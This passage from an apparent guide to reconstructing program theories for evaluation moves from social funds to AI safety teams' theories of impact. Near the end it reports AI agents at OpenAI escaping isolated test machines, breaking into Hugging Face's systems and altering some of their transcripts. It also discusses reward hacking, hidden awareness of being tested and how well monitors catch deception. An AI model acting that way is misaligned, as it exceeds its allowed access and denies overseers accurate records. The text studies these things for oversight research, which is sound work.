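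### Weighing rival explanations

Several choices can support a theory more strongly than one, but only under certain conditions. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a university research unit believes about breakfast clubs. Theory A is that its staff think the clubs work by relieving hunger, and theory B is that they think the clubs work by getting children to school on time. The unit has run a trial in poor districts, hired a nutrition scientist and dropped a study of lateness. For each choice, the evaluator estimates how probable it would be if each theory were true. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column is for a theory the evaluator considers later.

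| Choice | A: hunger | B: lateness | C: publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a trial in poor districts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hires a nutrition scientist | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Drops a study of lateness | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All three (multiplied) | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.175 |

If the choices are independent under each theory, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities in each column. The combined probability of the three choices is 0.24 under theory A and 0.005 under theory B. If the evaluator considered A and B equally likely at the start, the probability of A is now 0.24 divided by 0.245, or about 98 percent.

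Then a colleague suggests theory C, that the unit chooses work that will get published. Journals are interested in poor districts and nutrition, and they had rejected the unit's first paper on lateness. Under theory C, the three choices have a probability of 0.175. If all three theories start out equally likely, the probability of A is 0.24 divided by the total of 0.42, or 57 percent. The probability of C is 42 percent, and that of B is 1 percent.

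The unit's choices are the same as before, and Theory A reached 98 percent because its only rival explained them badly. The calculation always divides 100 percent among the listed theories, even if all of them are wrong, so an evaluator who lists only weak rivals can make almost any theory look well supported.

Michael Scriven's general elimination methodology, which the European Commission's guide describes, offers some protection. The evaluator lists every plausible cause of an event, works out what traces each would leave, and looks for those traces. In this case, the evaluator should look for a choice that A and C predict differently. The unit's decision to drop the lateness study doesn't distinguish them, because it is equally likely under both. But suppose the unit also spent months writing a guide to cheap breakfasts for school cooks, which no journal would publish. If this had a probability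 of 0.6 under A and 0.1 under each of B and C, the probability of A would rise to 89 percent.

The choices may also be connected. If the nutrition scientist's salary used up the money for the lateness study, the third choice followed from the second, and the evaluator shouldn't count it separately. In the original comparison with B, the first two choices alone make A 91 percent likely. If a funder had insisted on all three choices, they would have been equally likely whatever the staff believed, and the probability of A would return to 50 percent.

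Habit and politics can have a similar effect. The unit may work in poor districts because its founder did, and the director may have hired the nutrition scientist to please the dean. The evaluator can add such explanations to the list, but unlike B, they can be true at the same time as A. Staff can believe that the clubs relieve hunger and still choose their projects to get published. In that case, A correctly describes what they think about breakfast clubs, and C correctly explains what they did. The calculation treats the theories as mutually exclusive, so the evaluator has to define them that way, for example by making A the theory that beliefs about hunger determine the unit's choices.

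The most useful choices for inferring a unit's beliefs are those that went against its other interests. If its staff continued a study of hungry children after the funder had withdrawn, the journals had lost interest and the dean had advised them to stop, then money, publication and politics would not explain their decision well.

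## When documents, interviews and practice disagree

A research unit may choose its projects as if breakfast clubs worked by relieving hunger, while its director tells interviewers that they work by getting children to school on time. Both pieces of evidence may be accurate. Each kind of evidence tends to reveal a different sort of theory, and evaluators tend to make a different mistake with each.

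| Evidence | Theory it mainly reveals | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Official: the case made to parliament, funders or the public | Taking reasons written to win support for the reasons that guided the program |
| Gaps in arguments | Implied: what people must assume for their argument to hold | Crediting people with a belief they never held |
| Interviews | Espoused: what people say when asked | Accepting a reason that the respondent has just made up or the interviewer suggested |
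| Workshops and panels | Agreed: what a group will accept together | Mistaking a theory created that day for an old one |
| Decisions and daily work | In use: what people act on | Mistaking habit, orders or lack of money for belief |

### When practice departs from the plan

Practice sometimes departs from a program's documents because the people doing the work lack a skill, not because they hold a different theory. *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) describes a nutrition project in Bangladesh in which trained village women weighed infants and plotted their weight on growth charts. They were supposed to admit children who were malnourished or growing too slowly, but they admitted many others and missed many who qualified. When the evaluators showed them sample charts from their training, most couldn't tell which children to admit. An evaluator who had only the admission records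 might have wrongly concluded that the women had their own theory of who needed help.

Some sources conflict only because they date from different stages of a program. White's second example is social funds, agencies that pay for small projects, such as schools and wells, that local people propose. At first, a central committee approved all the applications, and the funds assumed that ministries with a seat on the committee were committing themselves to pay the running costs. This didn't work, so the funds tried a general agreement with each ministry. When that also had failings, some sought agreement case by case, others required local plans, and others set money aside for maintenance. An early manual would therefore contradict a late decision because the funds had changed their approach in between. White advises evaluators to reconstruct the new theory when managers have redesigned a program.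 If field staff have merely departed from the procedures, the evaluator should find out why.

A conflict is more revealing when the documents and the practice date from the same period. *Social Funds* (2002), by the World Bank's independent evaluation department, reviewed 66 projects that supported such funds. Nearly half explicitly aimed to strengthen governments, charities, private firms or community groups. But only 31 appraisal documents included indicators of progress toward this aim, and most of those counted inputs such as the quantity of training. In a random sample of 18 of the 31, about one project in six was reporting any progress. The evaluators concluded that most projects gave institutions a fairly low priority, and that targets for building things usually took precedence when objectives clashed.

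This is good evidence about priorities but weaker evidence about causal beliefs. A manager could believe that a fund would improve local government and still count classrooms because they are easier to count. *Contested Terrain* (Fox, 2020) describes a similar pattern in aid projects meant to give poor people more say. The projects' stated goals change as they pass through aid agencies, national governments and local power brokers, and official reports record the number of meetings rather than any shift in power.

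### Whose theory to reconstruct

If founders, managers and staff hold different theories, which one matters most depends on the evaluator's purpose. To judge whether the founders had good reasons, the evaluator needs the theory they held at the time. The theory the staff were acting on is more useful for explaining last year's results.

The Bangladesh project shows why an evaluator may need more than the designers' account. The designers blamed poor nutrition on ignorance rather than poverty, so they expected advising mothers to do more good than providing food. They had some grounds for this, since even the richest fifth of families had malnourished children and some people believed that women should eat less during pregnancy. Mothers learned from the advice, but many didn't act on it. Some were too poor, and others lived with a mother-in-law who ran the household. One focus group told investigators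 they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died.

The mothers' account explains part of the project's failure better than the designers' theory does. But an evaluator who merged the two would credit the designers with knowing about mothers-in-law, when their mistake was to overlook them.

Hansen and Vedung (2010), in *Theory-Based Stakeholder Evaluation*, note that practically all evaluators who consult several groups fuse their views into one program theory. They object to this and would keep each group's theory separate from the others and from the theory built into the program. *Theory Based Stakeholder Evaluation Applied* uses their model to reanalyze an evaluation of the reports that Danish municipalities write on the quality of their schools.

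Separate theories make a report longer and harder to use, so evaluators should report them separately only when the difference matters. If a founder talks about confidence and a manager about self-belief, one theory probably covers both. If the founder expects hungry children to benefit and the manager expects latecomers to benefit, the evaluator should report both theories, because they predict different results. Carol Weiss suggested in *Which Links in Which Theories Shall We Evaluate* that when people disagree about a program's assumptions, evaluators can collect data on more than one theory but limit the work by studying only the links that answer key questions.

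A negotiated policy may need several theories from the start. *When the Theory Was a Compromise* (2026), a blog post, points out that negotiators look for consensus rather than effectiveness, and that each signatory may have a different idea of how the agreement will work. A single theory might therefore not match any signatory's view.

### Social funds and their critics

Carvalho and White (2004) tested the assumptions behind social funds in *Theory-Based Evaluation: The Case of Social Funds*. They drew on the same research as the World Bank's 2002 report, which they had co-written. By May 2001, the Bank had invested $3.5 billion in social funds in 58 countries. Most of the funds were independent of government ministries and exempt from the usual rules on hiring and pay.

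Managers argued that other public bodies would learn from the funds by watching them or working with them. Critics argued that the funds undermined those bodies by taking their staff, bypassing their procedures and disrupting ministries' spending plans. White later wrote that the evaluation considered both the official theory and the "anti-theory". The evaluators broke the disagreement into separate channels, several of which could do good or harm.

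| Channel | Hoped-for effect | Feared effect | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Government agencies improve to keep up with the fund. | Agencies give up work that the fund takes over. | In Nicaragua, one agency seemed to try harder, but the fund had trouble matching another's technical standards for water systems. |
| Staff and money | The fund draws on local effort that nobody was using. | The fund takes the best staff and resources from government. | Funds did mobilize local resources. In one of two countries, their schools and clinics may have gained staff at the expense of others. |
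| Planning | Public planning becomes more open and efficient. | The fund bypasses budgets and weakens accountability. | Harm occurred where funds were poorly integrated with public planning and spent a large share of public money. |

Officials had to take part in the funds' work to learn from it, so the evaluators could test learning by doing without measuring what anyone had learned. Among the 24 projects with detailed data, central government received more than a tenth of the resources in 60 percent of those that began before 1994, but in only 11 percent of the later ones. Central government officials therefore had less opportunity to learn this way over time.

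Ministries learned from the funds' example only occasionally. Guatemala's education ministry adopted a fund's pilot program that trained community members to help select and supervise teachers. Elsewhere, ministry staff tended to resent the funds' privileges and to attribute the funds' success to having more money. Officials who believe that have little reason to change how they work after seeing a fund succeed.

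The funds did less good for central government than their managers had hoped, and the harm critics described depended on a fund's size and how well it fitted into public planning. A test of the average effect on institutions might have found very little, because the good and the harm would have partly canceled out.

The study also tested the claim that projects would meet local needs because local people chose them. In Jamaica, Malawi, Nicaragua and Zambia, interviewers asked people to name their community's three biggest problems in the year before the fund approved its project. They asked this before mentioning the project, so that respondents wouldn't feel obliged to praise it. The project addressed the top problem of 22 to 34 percent of respondents, depending on the country. Even when the evaluators counted only problems the fund could have paid to solve, the range was 26 to 47 percent.

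These figures make the funds look worse than they were, since neighbors disagree and no single project can address everyone's biggest problem. The project addressed the top problem for the community as a whole in 9 of 17 places, counting only problems within the fund's scope. But head teachers, health workers and other leading figures often drove the choice, which helps explain why the funds built so many schools and clinics. Most people were satisfied with what they got, so an evaluator who had asked only about satisfaction would have concluded that the theory was right.

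### What a participant check proves

People who approve a reconstruction in a participant check recognize the theory as theirs, or are at least willing to be associated with it, but they may not act on it. For example, the managers of many social funds would presumably have agreed that strengthening local institutions was important, even though hardly anyone was tracking it.

White recommends showing the draft theory to program managers because they will have views on it "even if they had not thought it out explicitly before". This is a good way to improve the draft, but managers may approve a theory they did not hold before they read it.

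The wording of the question limits what the answer can show. Ehren and colleagues asked their 14 respondents whether each assumption fitted the intention of the Dutch inspection law. A member of parliament could have said yes while thinking the assumption false. An evaluator can learn more by asking three questions about each link:

- "Was the program meant to work this way?"
- "Do you think it does?"
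- "Can you remember a decision you made because of this?"

A memory of a decision is still only a report, but the evaluator can look for the decision in the files.

The evaluator can also add a few plausible links that no source supports, after warning respondents that the list contains some invented ones. If they accept these as readily as the real links, their approval means little. Ehren and colleagues recommend finishing the reconstruction before the check begins. The evaluator can then report which interpretations the respondents corrected, instead of changing them along the way without readers knowing.

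### When people reject the reconstruction

People may reject a reconstruction because the evaluator made a mistake, as the obesity team's evaluators concluded about their first attempt, or because the reconstruction is accurate but embarrassing. Argyris would have expected the second reason to be common, since he found that most people act to avoid embarrassment without admitting it.

The reasons people give for an objection are the best clue to whether it is valid. An evaluator can check a specific correction, such as "We stopped the football because the coach left, and here is his letter", but "This doesn't capture the spirit of what we do" is too vague to check. White reports that program managers most often respond to a proposed evaluation by saying the time is wrong, because they have just redesigned the program or done their own study, or because a new minister has taken office. He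 thinks evaluators should usually politely ignore these objections. But a manager who says the program has changed may be right, and the evaluator can check this by comparing the dates of the evidence.

It also helps to ask people separately. If a cook, a teacher and a governor each reject the same link for similar reasons without having discussed it, the evaluator has probably made a mistake. If only the person responsible for an awkward decision rejects it, discomfort is a more likely reason. A mistaken account can also embarrass people, so signs of discomfort don't prove that the evaluator was right.

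Sometimes a manager rejects a link in the program theory even though years of budgets support it. The report can describe the link as an inference from spending and explain why the manager disputes it. The evaluator shouldn't delete the link to avoid conflict or present it as the manager's belief.

### Perhaps there is no theory

All these checks assume that there is a theory to find. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) gives the strongest reason to doubt this. It describes organizations, such as universities, whose goals are unclear, whose members don't fully understand how their work produces results, and whose decision-makers come and go. In such places, problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a decision arise more or less independently, and what gets decided depends on which of them happen to coincide. In the article's computer simulation,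 decisions that solved a problem were less common than decisions made before a problem had become attached to the choice or after it had moved to another one.

Suppose a university opens a tutoring center because a donor has offered money, a dean wants something to announce and a room is empty. Someone then writes that the center will stop students from dropping out. An evaluator could reconstruct a sensible theory from that sentence and find staff who agree with it, but the theory would have played no part in the decision to open the center.

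The World Bank supported the first social funds in Latin America to create temporary jobs during economic reforms. Later funds had to build infrastructure, respond to conflicts and strengthen local government. Most were meant to be temporary, yet virtually all were still operating in 2002. The evaluators recommended that the Bank's reasons for support should determine the choice of instrument "rather than the other way around". The Bank may have settled on social funds first and then looked for problems they could solve. A more favorable explanation is that the funds were good at building things quickly and many countries needed that.

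The Danish political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen raised a different objection in 2001, arguing from a constructivist position that programs can help create the reality their theories describe. Dutch school inspection may be an example. If teachers come to accept the inspectorate's idea of a good lesson, inspection "improves quality" partly because it has changed what people mean by quality. A reconstruction can have a similar effect, since staff who read it may start working the way it describes. The evaluator then can't treat the theory as something fixed that existed before the reconstruction.

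Dahler-Larsen's later article, *Theory-Based Evaluation Meets Ambiguity*, argues that ambiguity is hard to avoid when many people with different interests help to write a program theory. It also discusses "Janus variables", which work in two ways. A social fund's independence seems to be one, since it helps the fund to build quickly but makes it harder to coordinate with ministries. An evaluator who gave it only a plus or a minus sign would leave out some of what people believe about it.

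The best reply is that an evaluator can still work out what must be true for the program to succeed, even if nobody has thought about it. In *Program Logic Foundations*, Hawkins (2020) holds that a program is an argument for a course of action, not a theory. His example is a proposal to rescue Socrates from execution so that Socrates can keep teaching the young. The proposal is sound only if Socrates hasn't already been poisoned, a rescue can succeed, and the young still need him even though Plato has written down much of his teaching. Anyone can examine these conditions without knowing what the rescuers believe. Hawkins wants evaluators to ask which conditions are necessary for a program to work and which are sufficient.

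For the tutoring center, the conditions might be that struggling students come, that tutoring helps them, and that they would otherwise leave because of their grades. If most students leave because they run out of money, the center won't do much to keep them, regardless of what the dean intended.

However, these conditions are necessary only for one route to the goal. The center might also keep lonely students at the university by giving them company, even if the tutoring is poor. An evaluator has to consider every plausible route before concluding that a program can't work. A list of what must be true is also useful for deciding whether to keep the center, but it is a reconstruction only if there is evidence that somebody believed it.

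### Testing a reconstruction

It is hard to tell whether a reconstructed program theory is accurate, and evaluators usually have to test its accuracy indirectly.

The cheapest test is to trace every link to its source and mark it as stated, implied or supplied by the analyst. For the Bangladesh project, part of the result might look like this:

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to mothers will improve children's nutrition. | Stated | White's account of the project documents |
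| Mothers decide what their children eat. | Implied | The project aimed its advice at mothers. |
| Mothers will pass the advice on to their husbands, who do the shopping. | Supplied | Without it, the advice may not change what the family buys. |

The evaluator can then remove the links they supplied and check whether the theory still connects the activities to the goal. If it doesn't, the connection is the evaluator's own. Lord Robert Cecil's map of British policy in Persia fails this test because it depends on a link the coder supplied.

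Evaluators have widely traced the links in a theory to their sources, as in Ehren and colleagues' page references and the quotations attached to some causal maps. Labeling the analyst's own contributions is just as important. The Dutch papers, for instance, conflict on whether schools should decide for themselves how to improve or inspectors should guide them. Ehren and colleagues wrote that the inspectors' advisory role "seems" to apply to schools that break legal requirements, and the word "seems" shows readers that the researchers resolved the conflict themselves. But tracing can establish only where a link came from, and a minister may have stated the link without believing it.

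A reconstruction that is much tidier than its sources is also suspect. In a passage quoted in *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, Weiss called many program theories "elementary, simplistic, partial, or even outright wrong". If a reconstruction has none of these flaws, the evaluator may have corrected the theory while reconstructing it.

A second test is to have two analysts work separately from the same material and compare their results before discussing them. Suppose one finds 20 links and the other 25, with 15 in common. Together they have found 30 different links and agree on half. The labels show which kinds of link they disagree on. If they share 14 of the 18 stated or implied links but only 1 of the 12 supplied ones, they read the documents in much the same way but filled the gaps differently.

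Hoogerwerf mentions that Axelrod's coding procedure includes a check on whether coders agree, but gives no results. In the therapy study that compared a language model with clinicians, the clinicians' maps of the same sessions differed a good deal from one another. High agreement would show that a method is consistent, but not that its results are correct, because two analysts with the same training can make the same mistake.

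When people have already written down their own theory, an evaluator can hide it from the analyst and then compare it with the analyst's reconstruction. Saklad and colleagues did this with causal diagrams from academic papers, using language models as the analysts. Most of the links that even the best model drew were not in the published diagrams. This tests the method on espoused theories, because the diagrams show what the researchers chose to publish.

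The most demanding test is to predict decisions the analyst hasn't seen. Imagine a town council has decided on 30 requests from schools for a breakfast club. A colleague picks ten at random and hides the outcomes. The analyst reconstructs the council's theory from the other 20 and the council's papers, then uses it to predict the ten hidden outcomes from the requests alone.

Eight correct predictions out of ten are stronger evidence for the theory if the decisions were hard to guess. If the council approved eight of the ten, someone who predicted "yes" every time would also get eight right. If approvals and refusals were equally likely, someone tossing a coin would get at least eight right about 5 percent of the time, so the theory would have done quite well. The analyst should also compare the theory with a simple rival, such as "the council says yes to schools it has funded before".

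In a 2003 study of bail decisions in two London courts, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that a simple rule predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed all the relevant evidence, as courts are legally expected to do. The rule was based on what the police, the prosecution or an earlier court had asked for or decided. A reconstruction based on the law would therefore have described the courts' practice poorly.

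A theory that correctly predicts what people do may still not be the one they hold. A magistrate who usually does what the prosecution asks may believe that prosecutors are good judges of risk, or may want someone else to blame if a defendant commits another crime. Both explanations predict the same decisions except when the magistrate thinks the prosecutor is wrong.

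## Recovering the theory of impact of an AI safety team

An outsider has to judge an AI safety team largely by its theory of impact, which the team may never have written down. The disasters it hopes to prevent lie in the future, and if they never happen, nobody may know whether its work was the reason. Magistrates decide so many bail applications that an analyst can test a theory of how they decide on unseen cases, but this is harder to do for a safety team, which may choose only a few projects a year.

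### Theories of change written by outsiders

In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the consultancy Arb Research tried to supply such theories for most of the field. It sorted about 800 links, mainly to papers and blog posts from the year to November 2025, into roughly 70 research agendas, and gave most of them a line headed "theory of change". The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and said they lacked specialist knowledge of almost all the subjects.

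In their methods section, the reviewers explain how they collected and sorted the papers, but not who wrote each theory-of-change line or on what evidence. They divided the agendas among themselves, had ten friends read the draft, and asked 50 people in technical AI safety to quickly check their own areas. When a reader asked about AI assistance, the reviewers replied that they had written the whole review themselves, apart from some listed uses of language models, such as filtering links. They call some other parts of each entry, including the problems an agenda might help to solve, their "best guess", but don't say whether the theories of change are guesses too. A few lines contain quotations that seem to come from the researchers. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether the researchers stated a link, only implied it, or left the reviewers to supply it.

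No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One author, who posts online as technicalities, has said they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual".

The lines differ a good deal in what they explain, as these three condensed examples show.

| Agenda | Theory of change | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | The reasoning gives a readable sign of the model's intentions, so supervisors can catch misbehavior before it does harm, provided the reasoning stays faithful. | A mechanism and a condition |
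| Studying how training on one bad habit can make a model behave badly in general | "Predict, detect, and prevent" this effect. | Mostly the activity again |
| Improving a model step by step by adjusting its outputs ("iterative alignment") | Language models don't seem very dangerous, progress is smooth, models can't easily deceive at the first attempt, and so on. | A string of about a dozen assumptions |

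These assumptions might have to be true for iterative alignment to be enough, but it is much less plausible that the people working on it believe them. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work, and many of them may see it as a stopgap or just want a product that customers like.

On the review's website, the same text appears as the theory of change for a narrower agenda, *Inoculation prompting*. Researchers who use this technique prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that learning a mild fault won't incline it toward worse ones. This mechanism appears in the agenda's description but not in its theory of change. One inherited assumption is that training a model to do what we want will also lead it to avoid what we don't want. It fits this agenda badly, because there would be less need for inoculation if it were reliably true.

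The review's entry for OpenAI gives its public agenda for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as "None", though it notes that one researcher, Boaz Barak, "offers personal views". For Google DeepMind, the same field names a published document. OpenAI's staff may still have a theory of impact, since the entry lists over a dozen of the company's safety publications. It also quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers work on what they want to work on, and if so, OpenAI may have many theories.

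OpenAI has since published material that an evaluator could use. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running. This is a causal claim about how monitoring prevents harm, and it includes someone who responds to the alarm. OpenAI made the claim after an embarrassing failure, so an evaluator should check whether the company's earlier spending and staffing are consistent with it.

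Decisions offer weaker evidence so far. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (The Information, November 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models. This suggests that OpenAI sees some value in such research, but talks commit it to little, and it might want Goodfire's staff or products for reasons unrelated to safety.

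### From "principled decomposition" to "identify deception"

One of the review's shortest theories of change concerns sparse coding, an interpretability method for studying what happens inside AI models. Researchers first get a "principled decomposition" of a model's activations "into atomic components", and then "identify deception and other misbehaviors".

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers would like each number, or neuron, to represent one thing, but many neurons seem to respond to several. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been "superposition", in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

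Sparse coding is meant to separate them. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training favors a close match to *x* in which nearly all *f* values are zero, so a few features account for any one activation. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and decide what it represents. They might call a feature "deception" if it is strong only when the model is lying.

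Restated as if-then propositions, the review's line becomes:

1. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations, they will get components that each represent one concept.
2. If they have these components, they can identify deception and other misbehavior.

The line stops there, before anybody is safer. Completing it takes at least four warrants.

| Warrant | Status |
|---|---|
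| Deception has a recognizable form inside the model. | Implied |
| The decomposition captures that form. | Implied |
| Someone looks at the relevant features in time. | Supplied |
| Someone acts on what they find. | Supplied |

The second proposition depends on the first two warrants. The last two are needed only to get from identifying deception to preventing harm, which the line doesn't mention.

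The first warrant has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that some lies leave a trace inside the model, which may let an auditor discover that it lies. The strong version is that every important lie leaves a trace, which an auditor would need to certify a model as honest. The review's line fits both versions, and a team that hopes only to catch some lies shouldn't have to defend the strong one.

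### How well the warrants hold up

Some evidence suggests that misbehavior has a recognizable internal form. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, and the company built detectors for that signal. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A model can also cheat without trying to deceive anyone, and deception may be harder to identify. In its entry on lie detectors, Arb Research notes that researchers struggle to tell strategic deception from low-level reflexes, and that a model playing a liar may not intend to deceive. If several processes produce false statements, there may be no single feature to find.

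The warrant that decomposition captures deception has attracted more criticism. "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features", a paper that Arb Research lists, casts doubt on the word "principled", since two equally good decompositions can't both give the model's true parts. However, a feature could still help detect deception without being one of those parts.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also point out, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, that even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them would still be tangled, and some large connections might have no useful role. This is a serious problem for tracing how a model came to lie, but less serious for detecting when it is lying.

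Other work suggests researchers may not need a decomposition at all. Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that people can study a network's neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this approach on safety tasks. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. If these results hold up, the second proposition could be true and still give little reason to train sparse autoencoders, because easier methods would reach the same goal.

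Whether anyone looks depends on the company. Henry reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI after the July incident. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked into how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of those it evaluated. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or, according to Henry, in OpenAI's. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its researchers couldn't either.

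The word count suggests that OpenAI's investigation didn't rely on the model's activations, though it can't prove that nobody examined them. Henry attributes this partly to the tools being immature, so the warrant that someone looks may have failed here because researchers weren't confident that looking would help.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train them together until the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the tool when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being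 tested but didn't say so. Nothing in the training directly rewards accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

The last warrant, that someone acts on the findings, has the least evidence. An audit can find a problem that nobody fixes, especially if fixing it would delay a release. To test this warrant, an evaluator would need to know which findings changed the model, its training or the release date, and who made those decisions.

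### What Anthropic's team wrote in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published an account of its aims, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but had moved over the previous year toward research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

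This is only a partial test of the reconstruction above, because that reconstruction began with a line about a whole field. But Anthropic's researchers contributed a good deal to sparse coding, and Arb Research lists Lindsey under that agenda.

| Link in the reconstruction | In the December statement |
|---|---|
| Researchers can decompose activations into interpretable components. | No longer the main focus |
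| Decomposition is the way to identify misbehavior. | Dropped as the main route, since the team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction |
| Misbehavior has a recognizable internal form. | Kept, and applied to unwanted behavior in general |
| Someone looks. | Kept and made explicit, through monitoring and investigations of incidents |
| Someone acts. | Partly explicit |

On the last two links, Lindsey reports that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

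The statement also contains a belief that the reconstruction missed. Lindsey says the team has grown more worried that people will become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, because models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The review's line should have had a fifth warrant, that easier methods won't catch the same deception, because if they do, interpretability could work perfectly and make no difference.

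It is harder to say which links the team never held. The best candidate is the idea that decomposition was meant to find deception. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the motivation given in an influential 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They hoped that reverse engineering might help with "explaining current safety problems, identifying new ones" and perhaps anticipating those of future models. Deception would be one of many such problems. testingthewaters infers a rationale with four parts: models behave in unexpected ways, some of this behavior is harmful, interpretability can explain it, and it may predict more. None of the four parts mentions anyone who would use the explanations, so this reconstruction ends with knowledge, as the review's line does.

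A team that explains its past work after changing direction may give reasons it didn't have at the time. Lindsey's examples therefore need some care. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 only in November 2026, so it can't have caused a shift over the previous year, although it may illustrate an older worry. The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is better evidence of that worry, because it dates from May and already describes beliefs that a model didn't put into words.

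The team's other publications confirm that the change was gradual. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". Turner and colleagues published their work on tangled connections in August. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a different technique, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. These texts show what the team worked on and when, but not why.

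Lindsey wrote the December statement, but in late 2025 Arb Research listed Chris Olah's name beside Anthropic's interpretability team and Lindsey's beside a separate team called "Model Psychiatry". Lindsey was close to the earlier work and may describe it accurately, though an evaluator who wants to know why the team chose decomposition should also ask Olah. The evaluator could also check what Lindsey thought the research was for before the shift by reading a review he co-wrote at the time, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

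Anthropic's web page about the team gives the same account as Lindsey, of a move from mapping mechanisms to describing models' workings in plain language, but it comes from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation. A similar change at Google DeepMind isn't fully independent either. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving concrete safety problems. Their motivating example was work by Lindsey's team on a model's awareness of being tested, and Nanda cited it as an influence in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The two teams may have reached similar theories partly by reading each other's work.

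### Seventeen researchers, many theories

A team's public statement can also hide differences among its members. The best evidence of how far AI safety researchers differ comes from interviews that are now mainly of historical interest. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR.AI. He did so because many ideas in the field existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

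He asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. He also asked respondents to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to explain what it had done. It is hard to stop at "we would understand the models better" when the explanation has to end with a prevented catastrophe.

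Respondents were most excited about interpretability, tests of models' behavior, and governance research. But they disagreed about what kind of future this work would have to be useful in. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI might take over, and two explicitly rejected this. Four thought a very fast transition to far more capable AI was likely, and one thought it unlikely.

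These differences can give people separate theories for the same project. Someone who expects human-level AI to be a larger language model may study today's models to build detectors that will work on it. Someone who expects a different design can't count on those detectors working, and may instead hope to learn how to study neural networks in general. Two of McLean's seven would concentrate on current models however likely these were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. People with these three theories might all train the same sparse autoencoder, but they would disagree about whether to continue if its features didn't carry over to the next model.

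McLean didn't raise every topic in every interview, so he warns that when he reports that seven people held a view, the other ten didn't necessarily reject it. The interviews included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organization that several respondents criticized. McLean also asked people to give their own view of the world and avoid deferring to others, which suits a study of individuals. But a junior researcher on a team may reasonably rely on a senior colleague's theory, and asking them not to may produce an answer that has nothing to do with how the team works.

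A few respondents objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact. They may be right about some teams, particularly those whose theories have no effect on what they do.

### A protocol for a team that has written nothing

The following protocol is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. Arb Research worked from published texts and asked researchers to check the results, and McLean interviewed individuals. He mentions that an earlier project, MTAIR, tried to learn the field's views from its literature. Nobody seems to have published a reconstruction of a single AI safety team's theory of impact that combines texts, decisions and interviews, so it is unclear how well the protocol would work.

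The order matters, because the team's answers will change once its members have seen a draft.

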